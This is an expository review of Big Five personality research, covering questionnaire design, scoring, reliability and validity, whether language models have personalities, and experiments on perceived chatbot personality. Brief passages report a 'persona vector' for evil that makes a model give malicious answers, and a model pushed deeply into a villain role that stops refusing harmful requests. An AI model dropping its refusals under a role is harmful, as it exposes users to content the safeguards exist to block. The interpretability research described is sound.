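# Big Five Personality Measures in Affective Computing and Dialogue Systems

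## The Big Five, its questionnaires, and how a psychological test is judged

The Big Five describes human personality along five broad dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists measure these dimensions with standard questionnaires, or inventories, developed and tested on people. Researchers in affective computing and dialogue systems have since adopted both the dimensions and the questionnaires. Affective computing is research on systems that recognise, model or express emotion and related states. A dialogue system is software that converses in text or speech, from scripted chatbots and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa to language-model assistants. Researchers in these areas have used the Big Five to design a system's character, to record how users perceive it, to drive the moods of artificial agents and, most recently, to question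 language models about themselves.

How we can interpret such a score for a machine depends on what it means for a person and on the criteria a questionnaire must meet before psychologists trust it.

### From dictionary words to five factors

The Big Five came out of the study of vocabulary. According to the lexical hypothesis, the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with one another end up as single words in their language. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (Goldberg, 1993) traces the idea to Francis Galton, who in 1884 consulted a dictionary to estimate how many English words describe character. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert compiled a thorough list of 17,953 terms, according to *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (Völkel, Schoedel et al., 2020).

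Allport and Odbert sorted the words into four groups: stable traits (sociable, aggressive), temporary states and activities (afraid, rejoicing), judgements of conduct (excellent, irritating), and a remainder of physical features and talents. Most later work kept only the traits, some 4,500 words. Traits are stable, long-lasting and internal in origin, and observers must see a trait more often and in more situations than a state before ascribing it to someone. Emotions and moods are states, so a system that models them as well as traits needs to distinguish the two.

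The psychologist Raymond Cattell cut the 4,500 words to 35 variables in the 1940s, mainly because the calculations were laborious at the time, and concluded that they contained 12 factors. Nobody else could reproduce them. When Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed data from eight samples for the US Air Force in 1961, they found "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence". *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) describes later work that tested whether Cattell's selection of variables had itself produced the five. Warren Norman compiled a new list of trait words, and Lewis Goldberg had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives from it. The same five factors appeared. They also appeared with 475 common adjectives, and peer ratings gave almost the same structure as self-ratings. Goldberg had coined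 the name "Big Five" in 1981 to stress how broad each factor is.

Factor analysis is the statistical method behind these results. Suppose several hundred people rate themselves on a hundred adjectives. The analyst computes the correlation between every pair of adjectives. People who call themselves talkative, for example, tend to call themselves outgoing and tend not to call themselves quiet. The method then looks for a few unobserved dimensions, called factors, that would reproduce the table of correlations. Each adjective has a loading on each factor. When the factors are uncorrelated, the loading is the correlation between the adjective and the factor. If two adjectives load only on the same factor, their correlation should be about the product of their loadings. In one data set that John and colleagues report, ten psychologists described each of 280 people after an assessment weekend.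 "Talkative" loaded .85 on extraversion and "quiet" loaded −.83, which implies a correlation of about −.71 between the two.

The results of a factor analysis still depend heavily on the analyst, who chooses the words, decides how many factors to keep and names them. Peabody and Goldberg regard the selection of variables as by far the most important influence on any factor structure. For example, Dutch researchers who left out words for intellect and talent found a fifth factor of unconventionality, where English and German studies had found intellect or imagination. In Hungarian, the fifth factor appeared only when researchers extracted six factors. Across languages, structures of two or three factors are often more robust than five, and some reanalyses support a sixth factor, honesty-humility. John and colleagues still consider the Big Five the best working hypothesis for human trait vocabulary,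 though they find the evidence more complex outside Western languages. A factor also describes how people in a particular population differ, so if every respondent gave identical answers, there would be no correlations to analyse.

The table defines each trait and gives two items for it from the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire of short phrases. Agreement with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item indicates less.

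| Trait | What it covers | Forward-keyed item | Reverse-keyed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Breadth and originality of a person's mental life | Is curious about many different things | Prefers work that is routine |
| Conscientiousness | Impulse control, planning, following rules | Is a reliable worker | Tends to be disorganized |
| Extraversion | Sociability, activity, assertiveness, positive emotion | Is outgoing, sociable | Tends to be quiet |
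| Agreeableness | Altruism, trust, modesty, as against antagonism | Is helpful and unselfish with others | Starts quarrels with others |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety, sadness and tension, as against calm | Worries a lot | Is relaxed, handles stress well |

### The inventories and their scoring

The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items and takes five to ten minutes. Its items are phrases built from trait adjectives, because people answer single adjectives less consistently. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) presents a 60-item successor that also scores 15 narrower traits, called facets, three for each broad trait. Conscientiousness, for example, divides into organization, productiveness and responsibility. Soto and John renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" because "neurotic" sounds like a diagnosis, and openness "open-mindedness" because lay readers took "openness"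 to mean sociability.

A second family of questionnaires draws on the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a website with more than 3,000 items that anyone may copy, translate or change without permission or fee. Goldberg wrote most of the items and ran the site until his death in March 2026. The IPIP's 50-item questionnaire measures the five broad traits. The 300-item IPIP-NEO imitates a commercial inventory, the NEO PI-R, and measures 30 facets. *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) shortened the IPIP-NEO to 120 items, four per facet, with data from 21,588 people who had answered the long version online.

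Studies with very little time can use a ten-item form. The Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) asks people to rate on a seven-point scale how much they agree that pairs of adjectives, such as "extraverted, enthusiastic" and "reserved, quiet", describe them. Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues report in *A Short Scale for Assessing the Big Five Dimensions of Personality* that the BFI-10 takes about one minute to administer.

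Under IPIP's scoring rule, answering "very inaccurate" to a forward-keyed item earns 1 point and "very accurate" earns 5. For a reverse-keyed item, the score is 6 minus the answer. For example, four extraversion items are "Am the life of the party" (forward), "Don't talk a lot" (reverse), "Feel comfortable around people" (forward) and "Keep in the background" (reverse). Someone who answers 4, 2, 5 and 1 receives 4, 4, 5 and 5 points, a total of 18 out of 20. The BFI uses the mean instead of the total, which here is 4.5.

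Reverse-keyed items guard against response bias, the tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or one option, whatever the item says. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, or yea-saying. A respondent who answers 5 to all four items above receives 5, 1, 5 and 1, a mean of 3, exactly the midpoint. But the protection works only where the two kinds of item are equal in number, and in many inventories they are not. The next table applies the published scoring keys to an imaginary respondent who answers 5 to every item. (The IPIP questionnaire scores emotional stability; the table turns that score round into neuroticism.)

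| Mean score for answering 5 throughout | BFI, 44 items | IPIP, 50 items | BFI-2, 60 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Neuroticism | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

A respondent who agrees with every item looks markedly open on the BFI and markedly neurotic on the IPIP questionnaire, whatever their personality. Johnson deliberately did not balance forward- and reverse-keyed items in the 120-item form, preferring items that correlate well with one another. All four of its anxiety items are forward-keyed, so the same respondent would get the maximum anxiety score. In adults, the distortion from acquiescence is usually small. When John and colleagues modelled it separately in 829 students, the correlations between inventories barely changed. Soto and John point out that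 acquiescence varies more among children and among adults with little schooling. Language models also have response biases of their own. Balancing the items does not solve every problem either. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Measurement of the Big Five via Alternative Formats*, still count acquiescence and the effects of negative wording among the problems of the BFI-2's agree–disagree format.

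IPIP prescribes no fixed item order or number of answer options, reasoning that such variations make little difference to the results. That claim is about human respondents, and the sample instructions also assume a human. They ask respondents to compare themselves with people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age.

### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a measure across its items, its repetitions or its raters. The usual index of consistency across items is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

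α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

The formula works because items that rise and fall together make the total vary far more than the items do separately. Suppose five people answer three extraversion items and, after reverse-scoring, have these points:

| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
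| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The item variances are 2.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which sum to 5. The variance of the totals is 12.5, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5/12.5) = .90. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would also be 5 and alpha would be zero. If item 3 were reverse-keyed and the researcher forgot to reverse its scores, the variance of the totals would be only 2.5 and alpha would be −1.5. A negative alpha usually means a scoring mistake, or respondents who do not treat opposite items as opposites.

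A common rule of thumb treats an alpha of .70 as acceptable. John and colleagues report alphas of .75 to .90 for the BFI scales in North American samples, and correlations averaging .85 between two administrations three months apart. In another sample, of middle-aged people, the correlations between administrations averaged .74.

A scale can get a high alpha by asking nearly the same question several times. When Johnson shortened the IPIP-NEO, two of the four best-fitting items for adventurousness were "Dislike changes" and "Don't like the idea of change", so Johnson replaced the second with "Prefer variety to routine". A scale can also have a low alpha because it is short and broad. If items correlate .30 on average, ten of them give an alpha of about .81 and two give only about .46. According to the University of Texas' *A Note on Alpha Reliability and Factor Structure in the TIPI*, that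 inventory's design almost guarantees poor values because it measures each very broad trait with two items at opposite poles. The Colby Personality Lab's page on *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* recommends the full form for most studies, and the 30- and 15-item versions only when time or fatigue rules it out.

### Validity and measurement invariance

A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Validity is whether a score measures what it is said to measure and supports how it is used. Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence for it.

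Content validity concerns whether the items cover the trait and make sense for the people who answer them. The nine agreeableness items of the BFI touch on trust, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. The corresponding scale of the NEO-FFI, a 60-item short form of the commercial inventory, has five items on altruism and none on modesty. Items can also fail because they do not apply to the respondent. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model rating the statement that it leaves its belongings around.

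Construct validity concerns how a score relates to other measures. A measure of extraversion should correlate highly with other measures of extraversion (convergent validity) and weakly with measures of agreeableness (discriminant validity). In the 829 students, who completed three inventories, scores for the same trait correlated .75 on average and scores for different traits .19. Unreliable scales cannot correlate perfectly even if they measure the same thing, so researchers often divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. For extraversion on the BFI and the NEO-FFI, this raises the correlation from .73 to .73 / √(.86 × .82) = .87. The average same-trait correlation rises to .93 after this correction, but the correlation between openness on the NEO-FFI and on a list of adjectives reaches only .78. Those two openness scales share only part of their content.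 All these correlations are between questionnaires filled in by the same person, which is the easiest kind of agreement to obtain.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts something outside the questionnaire. In people, conscientiousness predicts school grades, job performance and length of life, and extraversion predicts leadership and status in groups. How well a scale predicts depends heavily on the outcome. Johnson cites an early comparison by Goldberg of scales built from correlations among the items or by the author's judgement. These scales correlated about .40 with the most predictable outcomes, such as other people's ratings of sociability, and about .10 with the least predictable.

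All of this evidence applies only to the population it came from. To use a test in another population, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both. Formally, two respondents with the same level of the trait should have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever population they come from. Researchers check first whether the same items group into the same factors, then whether the loadings are equal, and finally whether respondents at equal trait levels give equal answers on average. If the first check fails, the scores do not measure the same traits in the two groups. If only the last fails, comparisons of the groups' averages are misleading, but differences within each group may still be meaningful.

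A translation can break invariance without anyone noticing. John and colleagues mention a German study in which "temperamental" was listed as a sign of extraversion. The German word was probably *temperamentvoll*, which means "lively". The gap between people and language models is likely to be wider than the gap between English and German, and Zierahn and colleagues cite a study in which invariance failed.

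### Self-report, ratings by others and behaviour

Personality research on people draws on three sources of data. In self-reports, people answer questions about themselves. Ratings by others come from friends, spouses, colleagues or trained observers. Behavioural data come from what people do, which researchers can count, record or elicit in a laboratory. Each source has its own errors, because people flatter themselves, friends see them only in some settings, and any single act has many causes besides personality.

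Self-reports and ratings by others agree fairly well. John and colleagues reanalysed a community sample in which three peers rated each participant on the BFI. The correlation between participants' own scores and the combined peer ratings was highest for extraversion, the most easily observed trait, at .67. It was .60 for openness, .52 for neuroticism, .48 for agreeableness and .47 for conscientiousness, and averaged .55 across the five traits. Correlations between different traits averaged only .09, so the agreement doesn't come only from friends thinking well of each other.

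Broad traits correlate much more weakly with behaviour when the behaviour is one specific act. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on people showing that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about .20, while a stated intention to do a particular thing correlates about .47 with doing it. Squaring these correlations shows that traits rarely account for more than about 4 per cent of the variation in a specific behaviour, and intentions account for about 22 per cent.

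A trait can be real even if it correlates only .20 with a single behaviour. A broad trait summarizes behaviour across many situations, so it predicts a total over many acts better than it predicts one act. If twenty acts each correlate .20 with a trait score and .10 with one another, their total correlates .53 with that score. Soto and John describe the same trade-off in questionnaire design, where a broad scale predicts many things moderately well and a narrow scale predicts closely matched things more accurately. A single behavioural task is therefore a demanding test of a Big Five score even in people, and a machine's weak result on one such task should be compared with .20. A fairer test would measure many behaviours in many settings.

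### Four meanings of "chatbot personality"

With machines, there are more things to distinguish. Völkel and colleagues imagine a voice agent that takes calls for an insurance company, which might want it to seem reliable and trustworthy. The traits the company chooses are the agent's assigned personality. If the agent runs on a language model, the company would typically assign them through a persona prompt, which tells the model what character or trait levels to express. If a tester gives the agent the BFI, its answers are its self-report. Its behaviour includes whether it quotes the right policy and does what it promised the caller. The traits that callers ascribe to it after the call are its perceived personality.

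A dialogue system's assigned personality, self-report, behaviour and perceived personality can all differ. A phone agent could describe itself as a reliable worker, misquote every third policy, and still strike callers as careful and friendly. Self-report, behaviour and perception each have a counterpart in research on people, but assignment does not, because nobody specifies a person's trait levels in advance. If researchers prompt a model to act highly extraverted and then find high extraversion scores, the result shows first of all that the model follows the prompt. In people, decades of data connect self-reports with others' impressions and, more loosely, with behaviour. Researchers have to establish each of those connections afresh for a dialogue system.

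## Whether a machine can have a personality in the psychologist's sense

Psychologists have no single definition of personality. A common one, from Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, is a person's characteristic style of thought, feeling and behaviour. Zierahn and colleagues drew six characteristics of traits from the psychological literature and examined whether language models' answers to Big Five questionnaires have them. They concluded that the answers don't fully have any of the six.

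| Criterion | What a language model would have to show | Verdict of Zierahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Internal factors | Something inside the model that gives rise to its trait-like answers and behaviour | Mixed evidence, which many researchers read as negative |
| Stability over time | Similar scores when a tester repeats the test later | Too little evidence |
| Consistency over situations | The same tendencies across prompts, tasks and users | Scores shift with the context |
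| Differences between individuals | Distinct profiles for distinct models | Most models share one profile |
| Behavioural relevance | Scores that predict behaviour outside the questionnaire | Mixed evidence |
| Descriptive fit | Behaviour that human trait words and items describe well | Failure in theory and in practice |

These verdicts differ in strength. Some studies of stability over time got similar scores from repeated tests, another found limited stability, and most did not report the coefficients needed to judge it, so new data could reverse that verdict. Descriptive fit is the only criterion that Zierahn and colleagues find unmet both in theory and in practice. Psychologists also disagree about some of the criteria for people, including the first.

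### Inner causes or summaries of behaviour

Neither the usual argument against internal factors in language models nor the usual argument for them is conclusive. The argument against is that developers train models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so an answer to a questionnaire item may reflect only which words tend to follow which in human writing. But this does not show what mechanisms a network develops to predict text well. The argument in favour is that models often answer related items consistently, but a model can learn from text that "talkative" goes with "outgoing" without being either.

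Experiments that intervene inside a model give better evidence, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews several. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Chen and colleagues compared a model's activations when it was told to display a trait with its activations when it was told to suppress that trait. The difference is a "persona vector". Adding the vector for "evil" to the activations produces malicious answers on unrelated subjects, and subtracting it suppresses them. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. Accounting for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles took 4 dimensions in one model, and 8 and 19 in the other two.

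These results make it hard to deny that something inside a model corresponds to a disposition, but they do not show that the Big Five describes models. The main dimension that Lu and colleagues found runs from the helpful assistant to characters such as ghosts and demons, and the human inventories have no such dimension.

It is also uncertain whether human traits are internal causes. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, treated a disposition as a summary of how often someone performs acts of a certain kind, with no power to explain those acts. On this view, calling a colleague dominant means they have done many dominant things, such as taking charge of meetings. The psychologist Boag describes a lasting division between those who use traits mainly to describe people, including Jerry Wiggins, and those who think traits can explain behaviour, including McCrae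 and Costa. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* sets out a common objection to the explanatory use, which is that researchers reason in a circle when they infer extraversion from sociable behaviour and then cite it as the cause of that behaviour. According to *Age of Acquisition of Personality Terms*, many influential personality scientists seem to hold that the five factors are not real psychological entities.

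If Buss and Craik are right, the first criterion is too strict, because it would deny machines a personality for lacking inner causes that human traits may also lack. But a trait that summarises behaviour needs a record of acts from many occasions, and a questionnaire answer is only a substitute for that record. A person who agrees that they are a reliable worker can draw on years of work. A language model usually starts each conversation with no memory of the others, so its answer cannot summarise what it did in them. Anyone who defends machine personality on Buss and Craik's view should therefore count what the model does and give its self-report little weight.

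### Which individual has the personality

When a person takes a personality test, the respondent is obvious, but when a language model takes one, the respondent could be the trained model, the model together with its system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before every conversation), a persona the model adopts, or a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar choice when they ask which part of a language model, if any, could be a mind.

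If the individual is the trained model, stability over time is almost guaranteed. The model's weights do not change after release, so retesting the same version under the same conditions mostly measures the randomness in its word choice. Consistency across situations is very hard to achieve, because the same model can play a physician or a Shakespearean villain, depending on the prompt.

If the individual is the model with its system prompt, a company can change its personality overnight by editing the prompt. Callers to an insurer's phone agent would recognise this combination as the individual, and they could reasonably find its personality unstable even though the underlying model had stayed the same.

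A single conversation lasts minutes or hours, so stability within it means that the character at the end resembles the one at the start. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, a conversation gradually turned to the model's own experience, and the model drifted from the helpful assistant to a character that claimed to be conscious. If the whole conversation counts as one individual, its personality changed, as the railway worker Phineas Gage's did after an iron rod passed through his frontal lobe, but if each persona counts as an individual, a second one replaced the first.

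If the persona is treated as the respondent, it can hardly fail a stability test, because Beckmann and Butlin define personas as stable dispositional profiles that can be identified again. They consider the objection that personas are more like personalities than individuals, and reply that this view is coherent but that we need not accept it. The objection matters more for personality testing than for the search for minds, because a tester who chooses the persona as the respondent has already assumed stability. How long a persona lasts and how easily a user can dislodge it remain open questions. A persona prompt may also produce only what Beckmann and Butlin call a role, which is shallower. For example, a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed deeply into the character does not.

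The choice of unit also determines what counts as inconsistency. Suppose one model answers the BFI under 100 character descriptions, and its extraversion scores range from 2 to 4.5. The model is very inconsistent if it is treated as one individual, but the same scores show ordinary differences between individuals if each character is treated as one.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, in effect took the second course. They combined 50 short biographies with five item introductions and five presentations of the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Only the biographies differ in content, so there are really 50 characters, each questioned 25 times in slightly different words. One character is "usually very shy", which already answers several extraversion items. Reliable scores across such respondents show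 that a model can play different characters coherently, but not that it has a character of its own. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, instead treated each of 244 models as one respondent and found hardly any differences between them. The two results are compatible because the first study compared characters played by a model, while the second compared the models themselves.

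*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) concludes, more radically, that models' traits are volatile, distributed and dynamically generated, and need a "distributed" theory of personality. But volatility is to be expected when researchers treat a trained model as one person, and some of it may disappear if they assess something narrower than the whole model. Zierahn and colleagues also count it against consistency that models adopt whatever traits a prompt assigns, but a generous actor can play a miser without becoming less generous. Scores that shift when a tester rewords a question are stronger evidence against consistency, because the rewording doesn't create a new respondent.

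### Differences between models and links to behaviour

Most models give the same flattering profile, high in openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low in neuroticism. Zierahn and colleagues suggest that shared safety constraints and instructions may make models alike. This uniformity makes Big Five scores a poor guide for choosing between models. Models could still have dispositions that they all share, but the main purpose of a trait questionnaire is to tell respondents apart, and one that cannot do so is not fit for that purpose.

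Models may differ in ways that human inventories miss. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Contreras reports five factors in models' answers to 240 items: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The factors reappeared when Contreras split the data in half, though the overall statistical fit was poor. None of the factors correlated significantly with a BFI trait after correction for the number of comparisons. But with only 25 models, even the largest correlation, .53, could fall short of significance, so the factors may overlap with the Big Five more than the test could detect. In *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), Dregger, Petz and colleagues warn that this bottom-up approach may rediscover established traits under new labels.

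Whether a machine's personality scores predict its behaviour is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. Failure to predict behaviour on a few specific tasks is weak evidence against a link, since broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. Evidence for a link needs equal care, because a single persona prompt can produce both a high extraversion score and chatty posts.

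### Items that presuppose a human life

A person who rejects the item "Am the life of the party" has usually been to some parties and kept to themselves, so the answer is informative about their sociability. A language model has never been to a party, and its rejection of the item may reflect only that it has no body. Both answers receive the same score. A model that truthfully denies both this item and "Leave my belongings around", a reverse-keyed conscientiousness item, would therefore be scored as introverted and tidy.

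Questionnaire items about feelings are also hard to apply to machines. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites Li and colleagues' argument that emotional variability is not a meaningful construct for language models because they lack the biological mechanisms of emotion. If so, much of neuroticism would not apply to them. The argument depends on whether the trait is defined by feelings or by behavior, since a model can produce anxious text even if it feels nothing.

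*LMLPA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rewrote all 44 BFI items as open questions about language. For example, the item about being "depressed, blue" became a question about how far the model generates text expressing sadness, hopelessness or low energy. "Has few artistic interests" became one about limited range or depth in responses on artistic topics. Five people with a background in psychology reviewed the drafts. The draft item on a forgiving nature asked whether the model adapts to contradictory instructions, and one reviewer changed it to ask whether it answers rude users kindly. All five found neuroticism hard to adapt, and three supported putting the model in a stressful scenario.

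Rewriting an item can make it answerable, but it can also change the trait being measured. The new question about artistic topics concerns ability, whereas the old item concerned interest, and many people are good at things that don't interest them. Another reviewer replaced a question about disorganised sentences with one about illogical answers, so the conscientiousness item now partly measures reasoning ability. A model might score as neurotic because it often writes sad poems at users' request.

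Rewriting the items also makes it harder to compare models with people. Serapio-García and colleagues kept the exact wording to avoid introducing measurement error, and anyone who changes it has to establish measurement invariance again. Keeping the wording has a drawback besides the odd items, because *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that most of the models it covered had already been exposed to standard inventories, including the BFI. New wording may reduce that familiarity, though Zheng and colleagues' prompt still identifies the task as a personality test.

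Items that describe a machine sensibly may still not group into the dimension they are supposed to measure, and Dregger and colleagues treat these as separate questions. Zierahn and colleagues studied 244 models and found that adapted items could describe them sensibly, but the five factors still did not appear.

### Synthetic and artificial personality

Some researchers avoid many of these objections by claiming less. Serapio-García and colleagues call the personality of language models "synthetic" and say their method measures traits that people may perceive in a model's outputs. The strongest version of this position treats personality as a property of text. Readers can recognise an anxious narrator in a novel without believing that the narrator exists, and psychologists already estimate people's traits from their writing. The claim is also testable. Serapio-García and colleagues accept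 a trait as validly synthesised only if the scores pass all their reliability and validity checks, which models not trained to follow instructions failed.

A property of output needs neither inner causes nor a lasting individual, so failure on the first two criteria does little to weaken this position. It still requires consistency within a given prompt and a link between questionnaire answers and other text. Serapio-García and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that "latent" personality levels appear in behaviour, and the objections about internal factors apply to that claim.

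Dregger proposed a different definition in 2023, which Dregger and colleagues still use. It defines artificial personality as a machine's relatively stable tendencies and patterns of behaviour, which developers can design through language and other means and which give users the impression of an individual, humanised social agent. The definition covers only behaviour, does not assume consciousness, and applies to machines that cannot answer a questionnaire. A manufacturer surveyed 8,000 owners of robot vacuum cleaners and found that more than half had named the machine and 63 per cent of them said it had a personality, though Dregger and colleagues note that the survey was not representative.

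This gives a practical answer to the unit problem, because the individual is the product the user interacts with, whatever model runs underneath. It also replaces real differences between individuals with an impression of individuality. Its weakness is that it combines behaviour with perceived personality, which can differ, and Dregger and colleagues accept that users perceive personality even where nobody designed one. Testing for artificial personality therefore requires both a record of the machine's behaviour and ratings from its users.

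## Experiments on the personality people perceive in dialogue systems

Researchers who study perceived personality ask people to fill in the questionnaire about a dialogue system. They write or generate dialogue that suggests a certain trait, have people talk to the system or read its output, and compare the ratings of different versions. Such experiments are much older than language models, and the early ones needed only a few lines of pre-written text.

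### Dominant and submissive computers

In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) asked 48 people to work with a computer on the desert survival problem, in which partners rank objects by their usefulness after a crash in the desert. Half the participants had scored as dominant on a personality test and half as submissive. The dominant computer used assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive computer presented the same information as questions and suggestions, expressed low confidence and always went second. The researchers had written every response in advance.

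Participants recognised the difference. The published F statistics imply that, with the other factors in the design set aside, the computer's style accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings of dominance and 36 per cent in ratings of submissiveness. Ratings of warmth and competence did not differ significantly between the two computers, which suggests that users noticed dominance in particular rather than just thinking one computer was better. However, with only 24 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The two styles also differed in wording, stated confidence and turn order at once, so it is unclear which of these users responded to. Dominance is also a narrower trait than extraversion.

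Nass and colleagues saw the result as support for the "computers are social actors" paradigm, which holds that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another. This is a claim about users, so it can be true whether or not a machine has a personality. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) reports that even experienced users who deny treating machines as human respond this way. The reasons are less clear, and *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) still found little research on the psychological processes involved.

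### Similar or complementary personalities

People tend to prefer others whose personality resembles their own, and Nass and colleagues predicted that they would also prefer computers with similar personalities. As predicted, participants whose computer matched their personality rated it as warmer and more competent than mismatched participants did. They were also more satisfied with the interaction and with their own performance. The match accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in competence ratings, though the computer gave the same information in every condition.

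Later results were less consistent. Nass and Lee (2001) tested synthetic voices on a bookselling website, varying cues such as speech rate and pitch. Extraverted users preferred the extraverted voice, but Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2022), in *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*, note that the same effect did not appear with extraverted text. Isbister and Nass (2000) found that participants liked on-screen characters with consistent cues, but tended to favour characters whose personality complemented their own rather than matched it.

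Rahman and Desai review several newer chatbot studies, whose results also conflict. In one, matching a sales chatbot's extraversion to the customer's made people more engaged and more willing to buy. In another, people disclosed more to a chatbot whose dominance matched their own. However, Spagnolli and colleagues found no significant benefit from matching a text-based health assistant to the user's Big Five profile. Amin Kuhail and colleagues matched an advising chatbot to users on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and found significant effects mainly for extraversion.

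Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers test for similarity. If everyone prefers an extraverted agent, extraverts will seem to want an agent like themselves and introverts one unlike themselves, even though the user's personality makes no difference. To show that similarity matters, an experiment needs a crossover, in which extraverts prefer the extraverted agent and introverts prefer the introverted one. Nass and colleagues found a crossover for dominance, but other studies found only half of one. Völkel and Kaya found that highly agreeable users preferred a highly agreeable chatbot, but disagreeable users did not prefer a disagreeable one. Andrist and colleagues found a similarity effect with a robot, but only among introverts.

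### Generating text for a target trait

Hand-written scripts like those of Nass and colleagues cannot adapt to a new user or topic. In *Towards Personality-Based User Adaptation*, Mairesse and Walker describe PERSONAGE, a program that generates text expressing a chosen personality trait. They built and tested it in five steps.

1. They collected findings from psycholinguistics on how people with different traits speak and write. Extraverts, for instance, talk more than introverts.
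2. They turned these findings into 67 parameters that a text generator could control. Some decide which facts to mention and whether to favour good or bad ones. Others control sentence structure, word choice, hedges such as "kind of" and fillers such as "you know".
3. For each end of each trait, they chose parameter settings that the findings supported. The extraverted setting, for example, makes the text longer.
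4. The program then used these settings to write restaurant recommendations.
5. Human judges read each recommendation and rated the personality of its speaker with the TIPI, from 1 to 7.

Mairesse and Walker report that judges who rated a program's restaurant recommendations agreed significantly with one another and perceived the personality that the program was meant to convey. In one introverted recommendation, the program wrote only that a restaurant called Chimichurri Grill "isn't as bad as the others", and three judges gave it an average extraversion score of 1.00. The extraverted version praised the food and the waiters at length, added "you know", and scored 6.33. The low and high examples published for the other traits had closer scores: 2.00 and 5.75 for agreeableness, 2.92 and 6.00 for emotional stability, 3.00 and 6.00 for conscientiousness, and 3.50 and 5.00 for openness.

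The same examples show that readers of text cannot tell which trait a phrase is meant to convey when it is used for more than one. The phrase "isn't as bad as the others" appears in both the introverted and the disagreeable recommendations, and the hesitation "Err..." appears in both the careless recommendation and the one low in openness.

With a language model, researchers can replace the 67 parameters with a persona prompt made of trait adjectives. This is much easier and allows free conversation, but researchers no longer know which cues they are varying. Mairesse and Walker could correlate each parameter with the judges' ratings to find out which ones mattered. Researchers who prompt a model to be "talkative" have to analyse its output to learn what the prompt changed.

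### Which traits come across in text

Small changes in wording can affect several perceived traits at once. Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer (2024), in *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*, showed 168 people nine short exchanges in German, laid out like Twitter posts, and told them that a bot had written the replies. Each participant saw one of four versions of the replies and rated the bot on the TIPI and other scales. In one exchange, a user complained about a noisy graphics card. The plain version explained that the noise was harmless. The social version first said "Oh no! I'm sorry to hear that." The responsive version first repeated the complaint as a question, and the fourth version did both. The table gives the mean ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

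| Rating | Plain | Social | Responsive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.74 | 3.95 | 3.41 | 4.26 |
| Agreeableness | 3.95 | 4.90 | 3.67 | 3.94 |
| Openness | 2.86 | 3.97 | 3.58 | 3.51 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.97 | 5.49 | 5.62 | 5.22 |
| Neuroticism | 1.76 | 2.29 | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Competence | 5.45 | 5.43 | 5.15 | 5.10 |
| Trust | 4.99 | 4.97 | 4.77 | 4.52 |

The social phrases raised perceived extraversion by 1.2 points, but they also significantly raised agreeableness, openness and neuroticism. The bot with the highest extraversion score was barely above the midpoint of the scale, so the phrases made it seem less introverted rather than clearly extraverted. Repeating the complaint as a question cancelled the gain in agreeableness. Heppner and colleagues suspect this happened because their responsive phrases were repetitive and sounded mechanical. The effect of "I'm sorry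 to hear that" depended on the sentence before it, so designers cannot assume that the effects of individual cues add up.

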